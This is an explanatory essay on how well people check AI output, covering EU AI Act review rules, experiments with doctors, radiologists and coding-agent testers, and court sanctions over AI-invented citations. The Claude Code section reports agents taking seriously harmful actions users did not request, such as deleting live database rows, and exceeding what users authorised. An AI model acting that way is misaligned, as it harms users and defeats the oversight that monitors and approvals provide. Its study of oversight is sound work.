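The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) describe adequate human review in paragraphs 133 to 138, in more detail than most insurance forms do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the rules.

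The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and professional judgement, and must deliberately examine the substance of the text, which includes at least checking the facts. If the publisher relies on editorial control instead, someone such as an editor-in-chief must have the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and must use that authority in practice.

The Commission does not count a spelling check, the mere existence of an editorial policy, an automated review, or "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" as human review. In one of its examples, a second AI system reviews and edits a website's AI-written articles before a human editor checks the grammar. Those articles need a label even though a person approved each one.

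The person or organisation with editorial responsibility must hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication. Readers should be able to easily find out who that is and how to contact them, for instance in a website's legal information. The publisher can name a company or a job title, so the reader may never learn who checked the article.

A publisher can also lose the exemption after the review. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change to an approved text, the publisher must label the result or have it reviewed again. For example, if a newspaper approves an article about a town council and then uses AI to produce a summary and a Polish translation, each needs its own human review to be published without a label.

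This rule partly addresses the failure in CNN's report on Zachary Young, in which a banner appeared without the scrutiny the story had received. But it applies only to changes made with AI, so a human editor who adds a false headline after review doesn't trigger the labelling duty, although the headline could still lead to a libel suit.

The exemption frees the publisher from the label but does not certify anything about the text. A competent reviewer can check the facts, miss a serious error and still meet the conditions, while an accurate article that nobody reviewed needs a label. The guidelines set no minimum reviewing time or detection rate, *d*. Article 50(4) does not require review either, because a publisher with thousands of AI-written articles can label them all.

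The exemption is also narrower than its wording might suggest. It applies only to text, so a broadcaster that carefully checks a realistic AI-generated video of a politician must still disclose that the video is artificial. It leaves out an AI-drafted message from a doctor to a patient, because private professional correspondence isn't "published". The Commission also leaves out a consultant's AI-assisted advice to a client and AI-generated fantasy novels, but it includes a weather institute's storm warning on social media and a listed company's report to investors.

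Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026. Publishers must label texts published on or after that date even if they generated them earlier, unless the texts qualify for the exemption. The 2026 amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, did not delay this duty. They did give some developers until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate requirement that AI systems mark their output in a machine-detectable form.

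A publisher that breaks the labelling rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A published article looks much the same after a careful review as after a quick glance, so regulators may have to ask publishers how they review articles.

Publishers can prepare for such questions by following a code of practice. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June and described the code as voluntary. Under the guidelines, if the Commission assesses a code as adequate, regulators focus on whether signatories follow it, and may count doing so in a signatory's favour when setting a fine. Publishers that have not signed must show in other ways that they comply, and should expect more detailed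 questions.

### Oversight of high-risk AI systems

Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny.

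These provisions generally don't require a person to approve each output. An employer could satisfy Article 14 with a recruiter who monitors the screening system's performance and steps in when something looks wrong, without clearing every output. People may also rarely intervene even when a system gives them every means to do so.

Article 14 does require per-output clearance for remote biometric identification, in which a system compares people's faces or other physical features with a database, typically from a distance and without their active involvement. If the system reports a match, nobody may act on it until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't apply to unlocking a phone with a face, because the phone only confirms that the person is who they claim to be.

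For the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists, including recruitment and remote biometric identification, these requirements were due to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50(4). The 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The two-person rule is therefore not yet in force. Once it is, EU or national lawmakers who consider the double check disproportionate can still exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are among the most likely users of the technology.

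## Experiments on people checking AI output

Researchers have measured the detection rate, *d*, by planting faults in AI output. In several recent experiments, reviewers missed more than half of the faults but did much better on some tasks than others.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command.

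Anthropic put the same commands through "auto mode", in which software checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. The software blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six that the software allowed. Both the testers and the software allowed the remaining 110 commands, about a tenth of the total.

The testers also did worse as their sessions went on, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The obvious explanation is approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

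It's hard to tell whether the artificial setting made the testers more or less careful. They had no code of their own to lose, but they knew they were being evaluated. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a harmful command in real work may look more ordinary.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A plan describes a whole piece of work, and a user may reject it because they want something else, so the 39% is evidence that users engage with the plans, not that they find faults in them. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have reduced the number of requests they see by using a mode that skips permission requests or by clicking "don't ask again" for the tool that runs typed commands.

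Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each. In 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto-mode sessions, the agent did something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. These percentages don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use, because they exclude unflagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier.

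Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. It designed the comparison itself, and it benefits if customers let the agent work longer without interruption. The testers' low score is probably the most reliable result, since it comes from a simple count of approvals and rejections.

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a less favourable result for the software, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. Some of those actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so attentive users do catch some.

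In the 2026 post, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. These reviews will achieve little if people do them the way the testers did. They depend on people paying more attention to a few important decisions than to many minor ones. The figures on plans suggest that people do this, but don't prove it.

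### Doctors and AI-drafted replies

The testers were not necessarily experts in what they were approving, but the participants in a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in *npj Digital Medicine* clearly were. The researchers recruited 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites and showed them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to edit and "send" in a simulation.

Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a typo in the name of a medicine, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and missed diabetic ketoacidosis in a child. The draft described this last condition, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

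According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average, so *d* was about one-third. One doctor dealt with all four of them. Only five doctors noticed the problem with the child's reply, although anyone who read the patient's message with that possibility in mind could have seen the signs.

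For each faulty draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent it unedited, but at least 65% missed the error. So at least a fifth of the doctors edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital that treated any edit as proof of a proper review would have wrongly counted these replies as properly reviewed.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The researchers suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less watchful.

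This was a small study in one hospital system, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so we don't know how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing a reply from scratch.

The simulation also required the doctors to deal with every draft, but doctors in real clinics often ignore drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several live trials in which staff used about 12% to 36% of drafts. In one trial, only 2.6% of drafts went out with little or no editing. We therefore can't infer from the simulation how many faulty messages reach patients.

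### Why people miss rare faults

In the simulation, 22% of the drafts had faults, but an AI system that hospitals were willing to use might make serious errors much less often. Each remaining error could then be harder to catch, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect by asking volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

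Professionals also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, even in their ordinary work. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the mammograms over nine months to keep cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

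Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six laboratory readers, so many of the missed cancers were not especially difficult to find. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in other ways, and the radiologists knew they were in an experiment. But we might expect people to try harder when they think a real patient is involved, which would have made the measured effect smaller.

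Psychologists usually explain the effect with two quantities: a person's ability to tell a target from everything else, and their threshold, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a target. Someone who has seen hundreds of normal images in a row demands more evidence, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms. They may also stop searching sooner.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found a large shift in the threshold (about 1.8 standard deviations) and no reliable change in ability. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report more extreme results, which can be a sign that researchers published mainly the striking ones.

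A change in threshold may not fully explain why the radiologists missed more in the clinic than in the laboratory. Their false alarms fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic. In the standard model, a threshold change that alone produced this fall would have raised misses from 12% to about 17%, but the actual rate was 30%. Perhaps they also searched less thoroughly in routine work, though 100 cases are too few to be sure.

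Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect is stronger when people learn after every answer whether they were right. In a search for something rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Many laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the problem for people who check AI output, because they rarely get such immediate feedback. But Evans and colleagues didn't tell the radiologists about cancers they had missed, and the effect was still large.

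Most of this research concerns images, and reading a contract or a medical message is a different kind of search. Anthropic's testers similarly had to find one dangerous command among many safe ones, but nobody tested them with frequent dangerous commands for comparison. If the effect carries over to text, a more accurate AI system would lower *d*, and the number of errors that get through would fall less than the number the system makes does.

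### When the AI's answer comes first

A reviewer of AI output also sees a proposed answer before reaching their own, and may accept it too readily (automation bias).

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

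| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so those cases alone would show little benefit from experience. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the best group got fewer than half of those cases right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated and that the results can't be applied directly to practice. A real product that was wrong on 30% of cases would probably lose its users' trust.

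In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues asked ten mammography readers to examine 60 cases unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The tool had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers typically found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye-tracking cameras showed that they also looked at these images slightly less with the tool.

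The readers did better when the tool marked something harmless as suspicious. They correctly cleared 39% of those cases with the tool and 21% without it, even though the tool was wrong about them. The tool displayed a score for each mark, and a low score may have reassured the readers. A mark also shows readers where to look, which is guidance they don't have when the tool misses a cancer.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). When the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature, the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. Among very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each figure comes from only 30 ratings, but the result suggests that specialists who know what the harmless features look like can reject the AI's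 wrong marks.

Reviewers differ in their attitudes towards AI as well as in their experience. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on people who judged AI suggestions, these attitudes predicted success better than demographic factors did. People also defer to an AI answer more often when it is harder to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

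### Programmers, journalists and other reviewers

Programmers can test an AI system's work by running it, which should give them an advantage over a doctor reading a draft. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent. The agent's work was correct in some cases, visibly failed in others, and in others contained a silent defect, one with no obvious sign. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A test helps only if it targets the fault. For example, running a payroll program to see whether it crashes won't reveal that it miscalculates overtime.

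Changing how an agent presents its work doesn't necessarily make people check it more accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) covers three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a display that listed the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster, which is useful, but they also felt more confident without being more accurate, which could be dangerous.

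In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), a very small study, professional journalists used AI to turn articles into short news videos. An editor found six major and eight minor errors in the results. The AI had introduced four of the major errors and five of the minor ones, which the journalists hadn't caught before filming. In one video, a character offered to start "training railings". Asked whether this was a real concept, the journalist replied, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." The study doesn't give a detection rate because it counts only the errors that survived, not those the journalists removed.

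In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts rated how far they agreed with AI assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the false positives but only 40% of the false negatives, so they too found it easier to reject something the AI had wrongly included than to notice something it had missed.

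The same difference arises in legal work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which reports no experiment, argues that a lawyer can look up a misquoted judgment but would have to repeat the research to discover a binding precedent that the AI missed.

That may be slightly too pessimistic, since an experienced lawyer might know the leading cases in their field without any research. But it does fit the results for doctors and radiologists, who had particular trouble noticing warnings and cancers that the AI left out.

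### Remedies that researchers have tested

One way to keep reviewers alert is to plant faults. Many countries do this at airports, where software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and notifies screeners when they have spotted one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends adding known bad outputs to approval queues to measure how many the reviewers catch. This would give an organisation its own estimate of *d*.

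Planted faults can also improve detection, but perhaps only for similar faults. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added extra Ts and pointed them out after each answer, the students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were Ts, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os.

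Letters on a screen are very different from legal drafts, but the result suggests a risk for any organisation that plants only one kind of error. Testing a law firm's staff with invented citations might make them better at spotting invented citations but no less likely to overlook a missing precedent.

Several simpler remedies have not worked well. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which forcing people to wait before answering, or showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at, failed to solve the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven approaches, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. Unlike the planted Ts, these bursts also led to more false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

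Another option is to mislead reviewers about their performance. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback and motivation both help. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar experiment with mammograms, in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report cancer. An employer that tried this would also have to keep deceiving its staff.

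The evidence on whether a second reader helps is mixed. Becker and colleagues cite one experiment in which a second reader reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it didn't. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve detection beyond what two readers achieved. A second reader should help most when the first has missed something plainly visible, as with the seven cancers that all six laboratory readers found. But both readers may relax if they work through the same long run of normal cases.

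Showing reviewers the AI's reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors first saw a language model's answer and later its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning did not reduce the influence of biased answers on the doctors, although the estimates were very imprecise. Like Relotius's notes, the reasoning comes from the same source as the claims it supports. A link to an original document may help more, but only if the reviewer opens it.

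Reviewers can also form their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues tested interfaces that make people think before accepting AI advice. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that these interfaces reduced over-reliance but that people liked them less than easier ones.

The experts in *EduPanel* could revise their own ratings after seeing the AI's assessment. They revised 21% of them when the assessment was wrong and 17% when it was right. *EduPanel* interprets these low figures as a sign that experts recognise problems without acting on them. But an expert who sees a faulty assessment often has good reason to keep their own rating. The experts may have trusted their own judgement, which would have protected them from the AI's errors but limited what they gained from its correct answers.

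This remedy also takes time. A doctor who writes a full reply before reading the draft no longer needs the draft. A quicker version would be to read the patient's message first and note the one or two things any safe reply must include.

### Which tasks people check well

The detection rates differ widely.

| Reviewers | What they had to catch | How common it was | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | A dangerous command | One request per session | 14% |
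| Primary care doctors | Errors in drafted replies | 22% of drafts | about 33% |
| Mammography readers with an AI tool | Cancers that the tool had missed | 23% of cases | 39% |
| Education experts | Wrong AI assessments | 25% of ratings | 44% |
| Radiologists in routine work | Planted cancers | about 1% of cases | 70% |
| Radiologists in the laboratory | The same cancers | 50% of cases | 88% |

Rarity can't be the whole explanation for the missed faults. The doctors missed most of the errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts had one, while the radiologists found most of the cancers when only one case in a hundred had one. These results don't rank the professions, because some of the faults were much harder to see than others.

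Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative because more of the conditions stay the same. They suggest that people check better when the fault is visible in the output, when they know enough to reach their own answer, and when faults are common enough to expect. People probably also check better when they have few decisions to make and each one clearly matters, but the evidence for this is the weakest because it comes mostly from one company's figures.

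Expertise helps only if reviewers apply it to the original evidence. The doctors in the simulation presumably knew the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, but most still sent a reply about a stomach bug. The very experienced aneurysm readers could look at the marked blood vessel and decide for themselves.

By these standards, people are well suited to checking whether ten cited cases exist and poorly suited to approving an agent's sixtieth command of the afternoon. Checking a medical reply for a missing warning falls in between, because a doctor can do it well but has to think about the patient as well as the draft.

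Film clearance partly guards against omissions, because a missing title report or licence leaves a gap on the insurer's form. A clinic could similarly ask the doctor to record, before the draft appears, whether a patient's symptoms need urgent care. This would catch only omissions that someone had anticipated, and a doctor who has filled in the same box 50 times may stop thinking about it.

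## AI work signed off in courts, clinics and offices

Field evidence rarely gives a detection rate, *d*, because nobody knows how many faults there were in ordinary work, whereas researchers running an experiment know how many they planted. Field evidence can still show who noticed an error and who bore the consequences. This helps to separate two purposes of a sign-off, finding faults and deciding who answers for them.

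### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every pleading and written motion in an American federal civil case. People without a lawyer sign for themselves. By presenting the document to the court, the signer certifies that:

- it has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay
- its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law
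- its factual claims have evidence behind them, or are marked as likely to have it after further investigation
- its denials of the other side's facts are reasonable.

The signer vouches for all this to the best of their knowledge, after an inquiry that was reasonable in the circumstances. Like a film producer's declaration to an insurer, this is a promise of effort. A lawyer can misjudge a precedent without breaking the rule, but an inquiry is hardly reasonable if nobody checked that the precedent exists. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

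Rule 11 requires the signer to check a document before filing it, whether a junior colleague or a machine drafted it. If the signer breaks the rule, the judge can impose a fine, make the signer pay the opponent's costs or choose another penalty, but the penalty must be no harsher than necessary to deter a repeat. The signer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

### The database of court decisions

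Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, mostly invented citations. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, so no professional had checked those filings. Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, analysed the American entries on 12 October and found 885 from self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

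The number of cases per quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter was about half over, with 117 cases, when Robert's article appeared. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. If that is right, fewer invented cases are reaching lawyers, and the decline is not evidence that lawyers are checking more carefully.

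Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were error-free. Charlotin states that the list doesn't cover all fake citations or all uses of AI in court. If a lawyer finds an invented case in a draft and deletes it, no judge hears about it. We therefore can't calculate an error rate per filing, let alone *d*. Charlotin told Robert that there weren't that many cases, "all things considered".

The errors were found because court filings have unusually motivated readers. In *Grimmer v. Citibank*, the bank's side identified four invented cases in the plaintiff's brief. In New York, a federal judge ended a case as a sanction for false AI citations, then ordered the lawyer who had filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had found them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

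*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) mentions invented cases that neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court caught. The court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later threw out.

### How one sanction came about

*Lnu v. Blanche* reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Charlotin's list includes an order from 4 November 2025 in *Lnu v. Bondi*, apparently the same case under an earlier attorney general's name. The entry records two invented cases and two false quotations in a lawyer's filing. The court ordered the lawyers to explain why it should not punish them.

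The lawyers also filed a motion to correct the errors, but in it they neither disclosed their use of AI nor apologised. On 3 June 2026, the court fined them $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It also imposed a certification requirement on their firm for two years. According to Vaquill, the judges wrote that a more candid motion might have led to a lighter penalty.

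Other lawyers have made their position worse in the same way. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, the court found that somebody had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases were supposed to support. The court called this a cover-up. The financial penalties totaled $110,204, the most for any American entry involving a lawyer in Vaquill's analysis.

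Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing didn't exist and tried to correct it by removing the quotation marks. The cases were real, but the filing still described them inaccurately. The lawyer chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had its own rules on AI and a training programme that over 200 staff had completed. The judge spared the firm and made the lawyer pay $2,500 personally. Correcting the filing properly would have required someone to read the cases, which the lawyer should have done before signing.

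### Penalties and certificates since 2023

The judge in *Mata* imposed a $5,000 penalty. Courts have since used a wider range of sanctions. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that one judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts dispute. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in the filings of one lawyer, who was fined and referred to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

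The amount lawyers are ordered to pay is still typically modest. Vaquill found a median of $3,000 among the 158 entries for American lawyers that gave a dollar figure, and some of those figures include the opponent's legal fees. Suspension isn't new. A Colorado lawyer was suspended in November 2023 after falsely blaming an intern.

Courts disagree about whether to require a separate certificate. The Fifth Circuit considered an AI certification rule for all its filings but rejected it. One southern state has amended its court rules to require filings to include a verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

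A certificate like this adds little to what Rule 11 already requires, though it may help by naming the exact check the signer should have made. As with any other signature, someone can sign it without making the check. In one Indiana case on Charlotin's list, a self-represented plaintiff got the court's permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained further hallucinations.

A certificate about legal authorities also doesn't cover invented facts. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A reviewer who confirmed that every cited case existed could still have missed the invented testimony, because finding it meant checking the trial record.

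### What careful editing costs a doctor

When a doctor sends a patient an AI-drafted reply, no opposing party is paid to find mistakes in it. The doctor is usually the last person able to judge the reply, and editing it takes time.

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Dartmouth researchers Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of an AI draft a clinician would change. They collected 146,000 conversations from one hospital system, each a patient's message and a clinician's reply, and used about 144,000 of them to train models. The results come from three test sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages.

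A language model compared each AI draft with a clinician's own reply to the same message. Anything in the clinician's reply that the draft lacked counted as an addition the clinician would have to make. Anything in the draft that matched nothing in the clinician's reply counted as a deletion. The researchers then combined two shares into one score:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Here *P* is the share of the draft that the clinician would keep, and *R* is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with extra instructions, had an average *P* of 0.20 and *R* of 0.43. To turn its draft into their own reply, a clinician would on average delete about four-fifths of the draft and write more than half of the reply themselves. The model's average *F* was 0.26, which the researchers interpret as 26% less editing.

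Clinicians scored 0.24, no better than AI, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another. Two competent clinicians can answer the same message quite differently, so a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong.

The content of the drafts is more worrying. The table shows how often certain elements appeared in clinicians' replies and in drafts from models given no extra instructions or training.

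| Element | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Question about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |

The models gave an opinion where clinicians often asked for more information. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman who was taking an acid reflux drug and complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require a change in diet, while the physician's reply asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor who checked only whether each sentence was reasonable might have sent the draft. Doctors in the simulated inbox often missed such omissions.

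Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says that a doctor who has to change 75% of a draft may spend longer on it than on writing from scratch. He guesses that the share must fall below 30% for drafts to help substantially. If the best drafts save only about a quarter of the editing, careful doctors may be close to the point where drafts aren't worth using. But nobody timed doctors in this study, and the hospital system wasn't using AI drafts for live messages. The commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may ask better questions.

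*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff in working clinics leave most AI drafts unused. Measured time savings have been inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their burden.

If careful editing takes about as long as writing, doctors who edit lightly will get most of the time savings. A hospital that buys the software to save time may discourage the careful editing it depends on. Signing off still makes the doctor responsible, because the message goes out under the doctor's name. But a patient who gets diet advice may never learn that the doctor should have asked a question, so the doctor may not be blamed.

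### References that nobody looked up

A reference is one of the easiest things in a research paper to check, because the cited work either exists or doesn't. Invented references still got through peer review at several of the largest computer science conferences in 2025.

The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that the machine learning conference NeurIPS had accepted that year. It found 100 invented citations in 53 of them (about 1%) and had people confirm each citation. Three to five expert reviewers had read every paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026).

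*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two references that were probably hallucinated. It counts a reference as hallucinated if the title is real but the author list is substantially wrong.

The lower figure is safer, because software that looks for fake references raises many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws its own earlier estimate that 17% of references in AI survey papers were untraceable. The software had garbled real references when it extracted them from PDF files. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) manually checked 2,530 citations that their software had flagged and found that only 739 were invalid.

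Xu and colleagues also found that invalid citations predate AI but are becoming more common. Between 2020 and 2024, an average of 0.89% of the papers they examined had an invalid citation, compared with 1.61% in 2025. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-technology conferences over two years, half of them at the most recent event.

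Peer reviewers mostly don't look for this fault. In Xu and colleagues' survey of about 90 researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Reviewers are unpaid and may face 30 to 50 references per paper, so it is hard to blame them. Checking the 2,530 flagged citations alone took 16 people about a month. Russinovich and colleagues' software scanned one conference for about four cents a paper, although someone still has to sort out its false alarms.

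When a fake reference is found in a paper, its authors take most of the blame. Reviewers approved these papers without catching the fake references, and because reviewers are usually anonymous, no one was answerable for missing them. The conference ICLR has since hired GPTZero to check submissions for fabricated citations during peer review, according to Fortune (2026).

### A report that the client paid for

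In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to an Australian government department on the computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth A$439,000. According to the newsletter dustincoledata, the report misspelled a federal judge's name, attributed invented quotations to her, and cited academic papers that did not exist.

Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the field, noticed the false references and told the press. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, as the Associated Press reported that October. The department said the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

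With Deloitte's name on the cover, the client department had someone to hold responsible, and it got some money back. But neither Deloitte, when it reviewed the report, nor the department, when it accepted it, caught the false references before publication.

Other large firms have had the same problem since. In May 2026, EY withdrew a report in which 16 of the 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken, according to the newsletter. KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis could confirm only 5 of its 45 citations. The KPMG report was about AI (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*).

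### Signatures without reading

People signed documents they hadn't read long before language models existed. In about half of American states, a lender usually has to go to court to foreclose on a home. If the borrower doesn't contest the case, the judge may rely largely on an affidavit in which an employee swears to personal knowledge of the loan records.

In 2010, it emerged that mortgage companies were producing these affidavits in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified to signing about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute, and he hadn't personally checked much of what he swore to.

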